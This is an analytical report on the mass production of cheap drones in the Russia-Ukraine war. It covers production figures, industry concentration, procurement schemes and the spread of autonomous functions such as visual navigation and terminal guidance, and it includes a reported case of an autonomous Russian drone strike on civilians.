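# Wartime Mass Production of Cheap Robots and the Spread of Autonomy

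## The war, the machines and the scale of production

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine and Russia have each built an industry that makes cheap uncrewed machines by the million. Most are small aircraft that a soldier flies once, into a target. Others drop bombs, chase enemy drones, haul supplies or attack ships. More and more of them carry software that can do part of the flying without a pilot.

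Drones now do most of the damage at the front. They accounted for four out of five Russian targets destroyed or damaged in 2025, according to Ukrainian military statistics reported in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). By September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Fedorov had overseen much of the drone effort and has reason to praise it, but drones' role in the fighting is clearly growing.

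The war has continued since US-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 ended without a breakthrough (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). In early December the two sides still had no date for another round, and Russia was attacking Kyiv daily.

### The machines

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot wears a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera and steers the aircraft, which usually carries an explosive charge, into a vehicle, a dugout or a person. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026) gives a price of $300 to $400. Extra equipment raises the price. The 117 FPVs that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 cost about $1,000 each. In early 2026, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Serhii Boiev, said that uncrewed systems had created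 a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep and that the next goal was 100 kilometres (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

Bomber drones are larger multi-rotor aircraft that drop explosive charges and fly home. They cost more than FPVs, but crews can reuse them.

One-way attack drones look like small aeroplanes and fly far behind the front. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran. It costs up to $50,000, according to Just Security, and Russia launched more than 54,000 drones of this type in 2025. Ukraine has its own long-range models, the most expensive of which cost around $400,000. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine gives their range as over 2,000 kilometres in *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones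 a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000.

A Patriot missile can shoot down a Shahed drone, but it costs more than $3 million. That cost led to the development of interceptor drones, cheap aircraft built to hit other drones in the air. The Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,500. Just Security reports that interceptor drones accounted for 70% of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

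Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, scout, patrol, and lay or clear mines, and some are armed. The army received nearly 15,000 of them in 2025, according to *Denys Shmyhal*, a press release from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The KSE Institute, a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated the ground-robot market at $252 million, according to UNITED24 Media. Together, these figures imply a price of about $17,000 per robot, but this is a rough guide because they may not cover the same purchases. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, still calls these robots experimental because enemy drones watch the last stretch of the route and radio links fail there.

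Sea drones are uncrewed boats, and the first were little more than floating bombs. The Security and Defense Council says they have a range of 1,500 kilometres and have destroyed or damaged more than 25 Russian vessels. Kostiuk and colleagues write that the boats pushed back a much stronger fleet and protected Ukraine's export routes, but did not give Ukraine command of the sea.

### Jamming, cable and software

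An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other sending video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, loudly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The picture breaks up or the drone stops responding to commands. This tends to happen in the final approach, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to a jammer beside the target. Many long-range drones navigate by satellite signals, which are faint by the time they reach the ground. An enemy can jam these signals too, or replace them with false coordinates, which is called spoofing.

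*Game of drones*, a commentary by OSW, a Warsaw research centre on Eastern Europe, estimates that jamming neutralised up to 75% of all the drones that the two sides used in 2024. OSW also estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, mainly because of jamming and armour.

One way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a cable instead of by radio. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries commands and video and cannot be jammed. The picture is sharp and arrives almost without delay, and the drone can fly behind a hill or into a building where a radio signal would fade. However, the drone is more expensive, needs a bigger battery, carries a smaller explosive charge and is less agile.

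The other way to counter jamming is terminal guidance, which lets a drone fly the last few hundred metres without needing a link to its pilot. The pilot picks a target while the video still works, and software on the drone then follows that target from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. Jamming that starts after the software takes over comes too late. Terminal guidance is one of several autonomous functions that makers now add to cheap drones.

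Drones controlled by fibre-optic cable reached the front in large numbers before drones guided by software. Ukrainian forces had fibre-optic models in 2023 but dropped them in favour of software, OSW writes. Russia fielded its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in bulk from early 2025, when they helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine tested new cable drones that March and delivered the first in April. The software had to work from the poor images of a cheap camera, and in 2025 OSW judged that it still could not reliably find the weak spot on a tank. Kostiuk and colleagues nonetheless date the turn to machine learning to that year.

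Autonomy software is still needed alongside cable control, because a drone that must fly 1,000 kilometres cannot trail a cable, and each cable-controlled drone still needs its own pilot in an army short of soldiers. The demand for autonomy therefore came from two practical problems, jamming and a shortage of manpower. Kostiuk and colleagues find that most of the autonomy used at the front is narrow software that helps with aiming and navigation, while people still decide whether to kill.

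### From workshops to state contracts

Ukrainians began using drones against Russian and Russian-backed forces in 2014, to scout and to correct artillery fire. By 2015 they were dropping explosives from the drones. Volunteers did much of this early work, and Aerorozvidka became the best known of their groups.

Ukraine's army entered the full-scale war in 2022 with too little money for its drone units. Volunteer networks raised funds from the public, and people assembled drones in home workshops, often to a particular unit's requests. Just Security puts FPV output in 2022 at 3,000 to 5,000, which was tiny by later standards. The artillery then ran short of shells. The National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) presents the FPV drone as the answer to that shortage and dates its arrival on the battlefield to 2023.

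That year the state began to provide large-scale funding through grants and defence ministry orders. Ukrainian brigades formed the first assault companies built around uncrewed systems, and in June 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. According to OSW, the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones in 2024, worth 114 billion hryvnias. Hundreds of firms now compete for such orders. Foreign money has also become part of the system. Powers (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the European Union paid out €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October 2026.

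### How many drones

That last headline contains a common mistake. Ukrinform's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026) quotes the ministry's statement that FPV contracts in 2026 were already 54% above the total for 2025, and that FPV deliveries had risen nearly 3.7 times. The headline presented deliveries as production, for which the ministry had given no figure, and reported a 3.7-fold level, a rise of 270%, as a jump of 370%. The ministry was probably comparing deliveries with the same months of 2025, because 3.7 times the total for that whole year would imply about 11 million FPVs, more than the president's forecast for drones of every kind.

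Deliveries, output and capacity are different measures. Deliveries are the machines the army received. Output is all the machines that factories and workshops finished, whoever took them. Capacity is the number that makers believe they could build in a year.

Delivery figures are the most reliable of these, because someone had to receive the goods. The defence ministry's release reports 3 million FPVs delivered in 2025, nearly 2.5 times the 2024 figure, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024. The ministry benefits from a large number because it is reporting on its own purchasing, and the count does not account for quality. Ukrainska Pravda's *Engineers, missile strikes and high technology* (2026) reports that some of the 3 million were unfit for combat, perhaps because they became outdated during the months army logistics took to distribute them. The ministry also counted 819,737 video-confirmed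 strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025. Even if each strike had used up a separate FPV, the total would be little more than a quarter of the FPVs delivered.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukraine's output at 800,000 drones of all types in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the defence ministry, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026), and outsiders can hardly check it because most drone procurement is secret. It could be too high, since the ministry seeks foreign funds and has a motive to round up. It could also be too low, since national statistics miss some of the drones that charities and individual units buy and that brigades build for themselves, as the KSE Institute points out. Just Security's figure of about 3 million FPVs "produced" in 2025 appears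 to be the ministry's delivery figure.

Capacity figures are the least reliable production numbers and the most widely repeated. In January 2026 the Security and Defense Council announced that Ukraine could make more than 8 million FPVs a year. According to Ukrainska Pravda, companies produce such figures by estimating how many facilities they could build, machines they could buy and people they could hire, and officials then cite the total to show the industry's potential. The government put the whole arms industry's capacity in 2025 at $35 billion, while planned domestic output was about $12 billion. Money and workers were both short. The 8 million figure is best read as an offer to potential funders. Boiev's plan to build over 7 million drones in 2026 can be read the same way, since Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* reports that he announced it at a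 conference on military aid, where Ukraine was seeking $60 billion from its partners.

Ukrainian officials have used the same figure for different quantities. In June 2025 Rustem Umerov, then defence minister, gave 4 million as both the number of drones manufacturers could build in a year and the number they would supply to the front that year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says* (2025). The army had by then received up to 1.5 million. A year later President Volodymyr Zelensky forecast about 10 million drones for 2026, as Костенко (2026) reported in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. By July he was saying that Ukraine "now" makes 10 million a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. He added a target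 of 20 million, with foreign support.

| Year | Delivered to the army | Built | Capacity claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 3,000–5,000 FPVs (Just Security) | – |
| 2023 | – | 800,000, all types (Euromaidan Press) | – |
| 2024 | about 1.2 million FPVs (calculated from Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) | 2.2 million, all types (OSW) | – |
| 2025 | 3 million FPVs (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) | more than 4 million, all types (Wall) | 4 million a year, all types, in June (Kyiv Independent) |
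| 2026 | FPV deliveries up nearly 3.7 times by October (Ukrinform) | about 10 million, all types, forecast in June (Костенко) | more than 8 million FPVs a year, in January (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine) |

Figures for interceptors vary in the same way, on a smaller scale. The state procurement agency was delivering nearly 950 a day in December 2025, according to the Odessa Journal. UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026) reports the same defence minister's figure of more than 1,500 produced a day in December and January. Both figures can be true, since the agency is not the only buyer.

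Russia publishes less about its drone production than Ukraine does. Ukranews (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Russia's statistics service recorded drone output in April 2026 as 117% higher than a year earlier, and that Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026. Ukraine has an incentive to give a high estimate when it asks for aid, but the growth rate comes from Russia and is consistent with an industry about the size of Ukraine's.

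The mass production of cheap drones may escape the controls that governments have used on weapons. Those controls have usually relied on watching a few points in production, such as a handful of large plants or a part that only two or three firms could make. Hundreds of makers can assemble a $400 drone from largely civilian parts, so governments have fewer such points to watch, and the drone's software costs almost nothing to copy. But the industry still depends on the Ukrainian state for most of its large orders and on China for many of its parts, and either dependence could be used to control it.

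## Decentralised production: how many makers, and who decides

Calling Ukraine's drone industry decentralised can mean that many firms build the drones, that many buyers choose them, or that many suppliers provide the parts. An industry can be decentralised in one sense but not another. Two hundred firms might all sell to one ministry, or all buy their motors from the same few factories. The supply of parts is fairly clearly concentrated, since most come from China. The number of independent makers and buyers is harder to establish.

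Production is decentralised when many independent makers decide for themselves what to build, so the number of factories is not enough to measure it. TAF Industries, one of the largest FPV makers, spreads its production over several cities to protect it from Russian strikes, according to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy*, but one management still decides what every site builds.

### Counting the makers

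Published counts run from 76 makers to more than 500, mostly because they count different things. The lowest, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Glib Kanievskyi*, covers firms with central state contracts. The KSE Institute counted companies active in aerial drones. President Zelensky gave a total in a speech that DroneXL reported, and Ukrainska Pravda's *A thousand drones and a million more to come* (2025) gives the number defence officials often quote. OSW (2025) counted new company registrations. The broadest count, from *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026), covers every kind of defence-technology firm.

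| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,500 | Savchii and Schönborn | all defence-technology firms in 2025, including makers of parts, software and jammers |
| more than 500 | Ukrainska Pravda | drone manufacturers, mid-2025 |
| 463 | calculated from OSW | companies newly registered in aircraft-making, 2022 to April 2025 |
| 450 | DroneXL | companies producing drones, early 2026 |
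| at least 150 | KSE Institute | companies active in aerial drones, 2025 |
| 76 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | drone makers with central contracts, 2024–25 |

The official totals may largely count firms that exist only on paper. OSW's registrations add up to almost the same number, but they include makers of ordinary aircraft, and a company can register without building anything. The ministry's 76 is too low because it leaves out every firm that sells only to brigades or charities. Of the 450 companies Zelensky counted, he described only 40 to 50 as leaders. Jan-Erik Saarinen, who runs a defence investment firm, said in Kyiv Independent's *Consolidation and capital* that only a few dozen were ready for the market. KSE's 150 is a minimum, but it is a better starting point than 500 for estimating how many working producers a government would have to deal with.

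### How much the largest firms make

A simple count of makers gives a workshop that builds ten drones a month the same weight as a company that builds 80,000. Economists correct for this with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. In an industry of 100 equal firms, each has a 1% share, so the index is 100 × 1² = 100.

Now suppose that five of those firms hold 15% each and the other 95 split the remaining 25%. Each large firm adds 15 × 15 = 225 to the index, for a total of 1,125. Each small firm has a share of about 0.26%, which squares to about 0.07, so all 95 together add only about 7. The index is therefore about 1,130. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives roughly nine, which means the hundred firms are as concentrated as an industry of nine equal firms.

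Saarinen estimates that a handful of firms make 80% of Ukraine's drones. If the handful is five firms of equal size, the index is at least 1,280, equivalent to about eight equal firms. Ukraine's industry would then be very close to the example.

Published revenues suggest a less concentrated industry. Savchii and Schönborn list the 2024 revenue of ten large makers, from $180 million at Deviro, which makes reconnaissance and strike aircraft, down to $23 million at Vyriy, which makes FPVs. Together the ten earned about $925 million, roughly 35% of the $2.7 billion or so that KSE's figures imply for the whole drone market that year. If another 140 firms had shared the rest equally, the index would have been about 190, the same as for an industry of about 50 equal firms. The true figure was probably higher, because some large makers publish no revenue and an equal split gives the lowest possible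 concentration. KSE also finds that revenue is highly concentrated among the leading producers, but does not publish their shares.

The two estimates also measure different things. Saarinen counted drones, which gives most weight to the makers of cheap FPVs. Kyiv Independent puts TAF's output at more than 80,000 drones a month. A year at that rate would be 960,000, almost a third of the 3 million FPVs the army received in 2025. *Ukrainian Dynamism* (2025), by the investment research firm Sacra, also credits TAF with 33% of the FPVs at the front. Both figures are rough, but a one-third share would by itself put the index for FPVs above 1,000. KSE nonetheless describes FPVs as the crowded part of the market, where many firms sell similar products, while a few proven models dominate among bombers.

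Production is most concentrated in long-range drones. Fire Point, founded in 2022, makes the FP-1 and FP-2 strike drones and the Flamingo cruise missile. Its revenue in 2024 was $103 million. Business Standard, citing another newspaper, reported that it had contracts worth about $1 billion for 2025. That would equal about 16% of Ukraine's drone output by value if all the money paid for drones delivered that year, but some may have paid for missiles. The Anti-Corruption Action Center, a Ukrainian watchdog, counted 107.4 billion hryvnias ($2.4 billion) in contracts for 2025 and 2026. That figure deserves some caution because it appears in *Дроны на миллиарды* (2026), in which Life.ru, a Russian state-funded outlet, summarises a Ukrainian newspaper report.

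Fire Point puts its share of Ukraine's drone strikes at 60%, according to Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day*. A firm with 60% of a market adds 3,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which makes the market more concentrated than one with three equal firms, however many smaller firms it has. The company denies that it is a monopoly. Its chief designer told UNN that at least ten Ukrainian manufacturers make long-range strike drones, and that Fire Point leads because it was one of the first to expand. Even so, the others could not quickly replace a supplier of that size.

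Investigators are examining whether Timur Mindich, an associate of Zelensky, secretly controls the drone maker Fire Point, which the company denies. Yuriy Gudymenko, who heads the defence ministry's anti-corruption watchdog, said in Kyiv Independent's *What's the corruption controversy around drone maker Fire Point?* that if a court found the company had lied about its owners, the army could have to stop buying anything from it overnight. He expected supplies to the front would then collapse, and his group proposed partly nationalising the company to prevent this.

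### Who chooses and who pays

The largest sums still pass through central contracts. The Defence Procurement Agency, which buys for the defence ministry, signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). In March Fedorov, then defence minister, changed how the ministry decides what to order, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov signs order on new approach to defense procurement of UAVs* (2026) reported. The new procedure runs as follows:

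1. Front-line units send in requests that state technical requirements but name no model or manufacturer, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Moves to Data-Driven Drone Purchases Using Battlefield Analytics*.
2. Software ranks the available drones by their results, using the military's digital records of strikes and orders.
3. The General Staff uses the ranking to set the types and quantities to buy.
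4. The agency signs the contracts.

Four-fifths of the budget is for drones proven in combat and one-fifth is for new ones, according to razomua.media's *Ministry of Defense UAV ranking*. The share for new drones matters to small firms because a drone that no unit has flown has no results to rank. In the summer the agency also opened a tender for heavy bombers and medium-range strike drones to any firm that met the specification. Viktoriia Kulchytska of the drone maker Trypillian welcomed the change in RBC-Ukraine's *Ринок дронів чекає об'єднання*, but warned that the drone with the lowest price does not always do the job for the least money.

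DOT-Chain Defence, a state-run online marketplace, lets brigades choose drones from a catalogue and buy them with their share of the budget. The agency signs the contract, pays the maker and arranges the transport. Drones in stock arrive after nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026).

Units can also earn drones through a scheme called ePoints. A unit submits video of its strikes, receives points for those the military confirms, and spends them on another online marketplace, Brave1 Market. Grey Dynamics reports that 95% of drone units were using the scheme by April 2026. In RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said units had been spending points worth about 5 billion hryvnias a month since the spring. That is about a tenth of the value of the agency's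 drone contracts, which averaged about 56 billion a month in the first half of the year. The scheme gives the most drones to units that already hit the most targets, which may not be the units in the greatest danger.

Much of Ukraine's decentralised market is the work of Brave1, a state body that links drone makers with the armed forces, investors, universities and ministries. Its grants range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias, roughly $11,000 to $180,000, and Hrytseniuk concedes that they are tiny beside what the state spends on finished weapons. Once the market supports a type of machine, Brave1 stops funding early work on it and moves the money to types that private firms neglect. In 2025 it promoted equipment that lets a pilot sit in a distant bunker instead of beside the antenna, and a year later this was standard for interceptor drones. Its staff also draft legislation, and by Hrytseniuk's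 count they have helped to change more than 50 government resolutions and six laws.

Some money goes straight to the brigades. New certification rules slowed deliveries in December 2024, and from January 2025 the ministry gave brigades $60 million a month to buy what they needed directly. Grey Dynamics sees a pattern in which Kyiv centralises, supply gets worse, and the ministry hands decisions back.

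Outside the state budget, thousands of charities and volunteer groups buy drones for particular units, and the brigades run workshops whose output is missing from official statistics. *About $150 for airframe, about $875 for finished glider* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how one manufacturer, BlueBird Tech, now sells its drone at several stages of completion. A unit can buy the bare airframe and choose the controls, camera and electronics itself.

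Purchasing choices in Ukraine are therefore spread widely, but the money is concentrated in the state, which Grey Dynamics describes as the only buyer of Ukrainian drones at scale. Foreign governments add to its purchasing power. In 2025 they paid about $6 billion directly to Ukrainian arms makers under an arrangement that Denmark pioneered. A minister can rewrite the rules for most of this market with one order, as Fedorov did in March. Grey Dynamics feared that his reforms would not outlast him. He has since left, and so far purchasing has continued to grow under his successor, Yevhenii Khmara. In October the ministry reported that the agency had contracted 300% more drones in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026).

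### How a complaint becomes a new design

The best argument for this arrangement is speed. Suppose Russian jammers begin to cover the frequency on which a certain FPV sends its video. Pilots lose the picture, and the unit's technicians fit a different transmitter and report the problem to the manufacturer through the marketplace or a soldiers' app called Army+. The firm changes its next batch. If it does not, the unit can spend its budget on a competitor's drone. Grey Dynamics estimates in one passage that this has cut redesign time from months to weeks, and in another to days.

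In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Catarina Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, says the main producers run large assembly lines, many of them underground, contrary to the popular picture of a garage industry. One factory she mentions makes 10,000 drones a month. Yet units often take the finished drones apart and rebuild them. They almost always replace the video transmitter, because the manufacturer cannot know which frequencies will be usable when the drone reaches the front. She thinks most Western companies fail in Ukraine because they have no engineers close enough to respond.

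Her account implies that production can be decentralised even when a few large factories supply most of the airframes, because hundreds of small workshops can still decide what the finished drones are able to do. The factories' market shares do not measure the workshops' role.

### What the variety costs

In the first half of 2025 the defence ministry approved 250 drone models for use, and Ukrainska Pravda argued that the growing variety did not always mean better technology or better-equipped troops. One drawback is that operators of fibre-optic drones may have to carry three to five control systems, because dozens from different makers are in use at the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone operators are about to stop carrying five different controllers*. The ministry has been working with manufacturers on a common standard. Fedorov called the collection of weak and overlapping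 models a "zoo" and promised to reduce it, according to Militarnyi's *Mykhailo Fedorov Announces Future Reduction of the “Drone Zoo”*.

Uneven quality has proved harder to fix. Grey Dynamics counts three attempts since 2022 to certify drones to a common standard, and finds that each caused delays and created new openings for corruption. Having many sellers has not prevented corruption either. In August 2025 anti-corruption investigators uncovered a scheme in drone and jammer purchases, with kickbacks of up to 30% of a contract's value. One industry insider told the Kyiv Independent that large parts of the industry had become a patronage network, with state orders going to friends of officials.

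Many of the firms are also financially weak. KSE finds that short-term debts have risen along with revenue because makers have little access to long-term loans. Kulchytska blames uneven funding and the lack of a long-term view of orders. Ukrainian law limits profit on military sales to 25%, which several makers say leaves too little for research. Fire Point reports a margin of 21.52%, so a firm with enough orders can still grow fast under the limit. Others can merge, sell or leave. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ* that larger companies are already buying smaller ones and that some firms now base themselves in Estonia and the United States.

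In September 2026 more than 400 defence firms asked Kyiv to create a single state body with real authority over the industry, because responsibility was split among half a dozen agencies (Mukhina, 2026, *More than 400 defense firms ask Kyiv to create one state body*).

### Russia's mixture

Russia's largest drone plant, in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, builds the Geran. It makes more than 5,500 a month, Grey Dynamics estimates, and met its contract target a year early. The estimated cost of each drone fell from $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025. Other estimates are much lower, but mass production of one design has clearly made the drone cheaper. Grey Dynamics argues that Russia has nothing comparable to Ukraine's feedback from the front, but doesn't need it for nightly bombardment with large numbers of drones.

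That judgement fits Alabuga better than Russia as a whole. Russia has its own volunteer makers and small developers. One, Ushkuynik in Veliky Novgorod, built an early fibre-optic FPV that Russian troops used in the Kursk region. In 2024 the Russian defence ministry also set up the Rubikon centre, which tests drones, trains crews and sends its own units to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. Because Rubikon both tests drones and fights with them, it can pass on what works without waiting for market incentives.

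The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, is produced differently. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Molniya Drone Family Expands* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has named 20 Russian enterprises involved in making it. They form a supply chain around one family of drones instead of competing with their own designs. Atlant-Aero is the main manufacturer, and the others supply electronics, communications, warheads and other parts. The family has grown to at least six versions, including a reconnaissance model and an interceptor. Most of the electronics are the same in all of them, so Russia gets some variety without crews having to learn a new control system for each version.

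### Copying and inventing

Russia's approach works well when it picks the right design, as it did with Iran's Shahed and with fibre-optic control. Ukraine's makers had mistakenly dropped fibre-optic control, even though hundreds of firms were free to choose it. Ukraine now copies Russian designs too. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to get analogues of Russian Molniia drones*, Fedorov announced that Ukraine would build its own version of the Molniya and said that many Ukrainian manufacturers already made drones of this kind.

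In October 2025 Tech Force Ukraine, a coalition of Ukrainian makers, warned that the country risked falling behind Moscow's centralised industry, UNITED24 Media reported. The coalition was asking for multi-year state contracts at the time, so the warning also served its members' interests. In November 2026 industry officials described a ceiling on Ukrainian arms output, and the head of the firm that makes the Neptune cruise missile admitted that Ukraine produces less than Russia. But a shortage of missiles is weak evidence about drone production, because missiles need heavier industry.

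Interceptor drones are the best case for decentralised invention. KSE dates their active development only to 2025, and by February 2026 they accounted for most of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv. Several firms had tried different designs at once, and the army could buy those that worked. Ukraine's long-range strikes are a more ambiguous success. A Ukrainian military spokesman told Militarnyi that the number of drones Ukraine sent into Russia first exceeded the number coming the other way on 7 October 2025. By then much of that campaign depended on Fire Point, which, roughly like Alabuga, had expanded a small number of designs very quickly.

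These cases are not a clean test, since Russia also has more money, more people and different targets. They do suggest that the better method depends on how quickly a design goes out of date. A power station does not move, so a drone that could reach it in January can usually still reach it in June, and a manufacturer that copies the design late but builds it cheaply loses little. An FPV has to cope with jamming that changes from month to month, so a factory that takes half a year to copy one will be producing an obsolete drone.

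This would also explain why the two countries' industries are most alike in long-range drones, where a few large producers dominate. Anyone enforcing limits on these drones, whether set by a government or a peace agreement, would know which plants to inspect. By contrast, closing the largest FPV makers would leave dozens of smaller firms and brigade workshops that already rebuild the drones they receive.

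## Autonomy as a set of separate functions

A workshop that can replace a drone's video transmitter can often also fit a small computer that flies part of the mission. People call the result an "AI drone" or an "autonomous drone", whatever the computer does. It may only hold the course when the satellite signal disappears, leaving everything else to a pilot, or it may find a fuel tank and steer the drone into it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by a Washington research centre, found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy and that Ukrainians often used "autonomous" for any uncrewed machine.

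A drone's autonomy is better described by listing the functions its software performs. The five most important are navigation without satellites, target recognition, tracking with terminal guidance, target selection, and coordination between machines. A drone can have some of these functions without the others. CSIS found that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi could fly parts of its route by itself, while a person mostly steered the final approach.

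### Navigation without satellites

A drone that loses satellite signals can work out its position by comparing its camera picture with stored satellite or terrain images that have known coordinates. The best match gives the drone's position. Between matches, software measures how the picture shifts from one frame to the next to estimate how far the drone has moved, a method called visual odometry. Small errors in the estimate add up, so the drone needs a new match from time to time.

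American Tomahawk missiles already navigated by matching images in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does this with a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts its price at about $100. Russia fits a navigation module of this kind, the Susanin, to the Molniya and to newer versions of the Geran.

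Ukraine's long-range drones also navigate by matching images, because they have to cross a belt of Russian jammers that CSIS describes as 60 kilometres wide. By late 2026, long-range drones on both sides routinely navigated this way.

Visual navigation fails where the ground offers too few features to match. Skydio, an American drone maker, could at first use it only below 30 metres, because too few features were visible from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog, fresh snow and open water cause the same problem for any system that relies on a camera.

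### Target recognition

Developers train a neural network on images in which people have marked the tanks, guns or soldiers. The network then draws boxes around objects in new images and gives each box a label and a score for how well the label fits. Someone has to set the minimum score for counting an object as a tank. Lowering it can catch tanks that would otherwise be missed under camouflage nets, but also causes more haystacks to be labeled as tanks.

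Recognition is most widely used off the drones, in software that analyzes their video. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, software in Delta, the military's digital battlefield map, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms, which would matter more if the software could fire. The 70% figure does not apply to recognition on a drone in flight, where a cheap chip has far less computing power.

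Onboard target recognition is spreading. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in June 2026, describes it as routine in Ukraine. A year earlier, CSIS reported that drones in combat recognised targets at an average range of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and that 2 kilometres was possible in good conditions. Inflatable tanks, camouflage, darkness and dense streets reduce accuracy, and developers have to keep retraining the neural networks as the enemy changes its disguises.

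### Tracking with terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over once the pilot has chosen a target. With the system made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target, such as a lorry. One algorithm then tracks the lorry, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the lorry's outline as it moves.

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that The Fourth Law's drone takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres. The pilot can therefore finish choosing the target before jamming disrupts the video.

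This was the only use of machine vision in attacks that had reached large scale by August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The share of drones that use it is unclear. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's output. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's drone.

A tracker can follow a patch of the picture without identifying what it shows, so smoke or a second vehicle can pull it off the target. CSIS also confirmed a weakness that OSW had noted. The widely used VGI-9 system could follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour but could not reliably hit the vehicle's weakest spot. Pilots expected a hit within a "reasonable radius", which will often disable a tank without destroying it.

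### Target selection

Target selection is the choice of which object to strike. Once a drone can recognise several objects and track any one of them, the extra software can be as simple as a rule for ranking them. Molfar argues that technology is no longer the barrier to attacks without an operator, because existing hardware and software can already do every part. But without an operator, the drone acts on every recognition error, because no pilot can call off the attack when the software marks an ambulance as a target.

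The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the Russian Molniya drone had chosen its own final target. Their evidence, as Meduza summarises it, was mainly physical:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six flew together, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
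- Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was unencrypted and held terrain images, and its code showed which kinds of objects the drone could recognise and attack.

The investigators believe that an operator programmed the route to the station and the software then picked out an object it recognised there, such as a propane tank. All of this comes from one side in the war, although the reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones. The missing antenna is the strongest evidence, since a pilot cannot steer a drone without a link.

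Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov says Ukraine is running its own tests of target selection in Crimea.

The problem reached Kyiv on a larger scale on 2 December when, Kryzhanivska writes, Russia struck the city with drones that had autonomous guidance. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, told the Financial Times that when jamming disrupts a drone with target-seeking software, the standard program keeps it searching while it has fuel, and another makes it strike wherever it is, according to a summary by vlasti.net. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov added that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. Jamming a drone over a city may then move the explosion from a power station to a block of flats.

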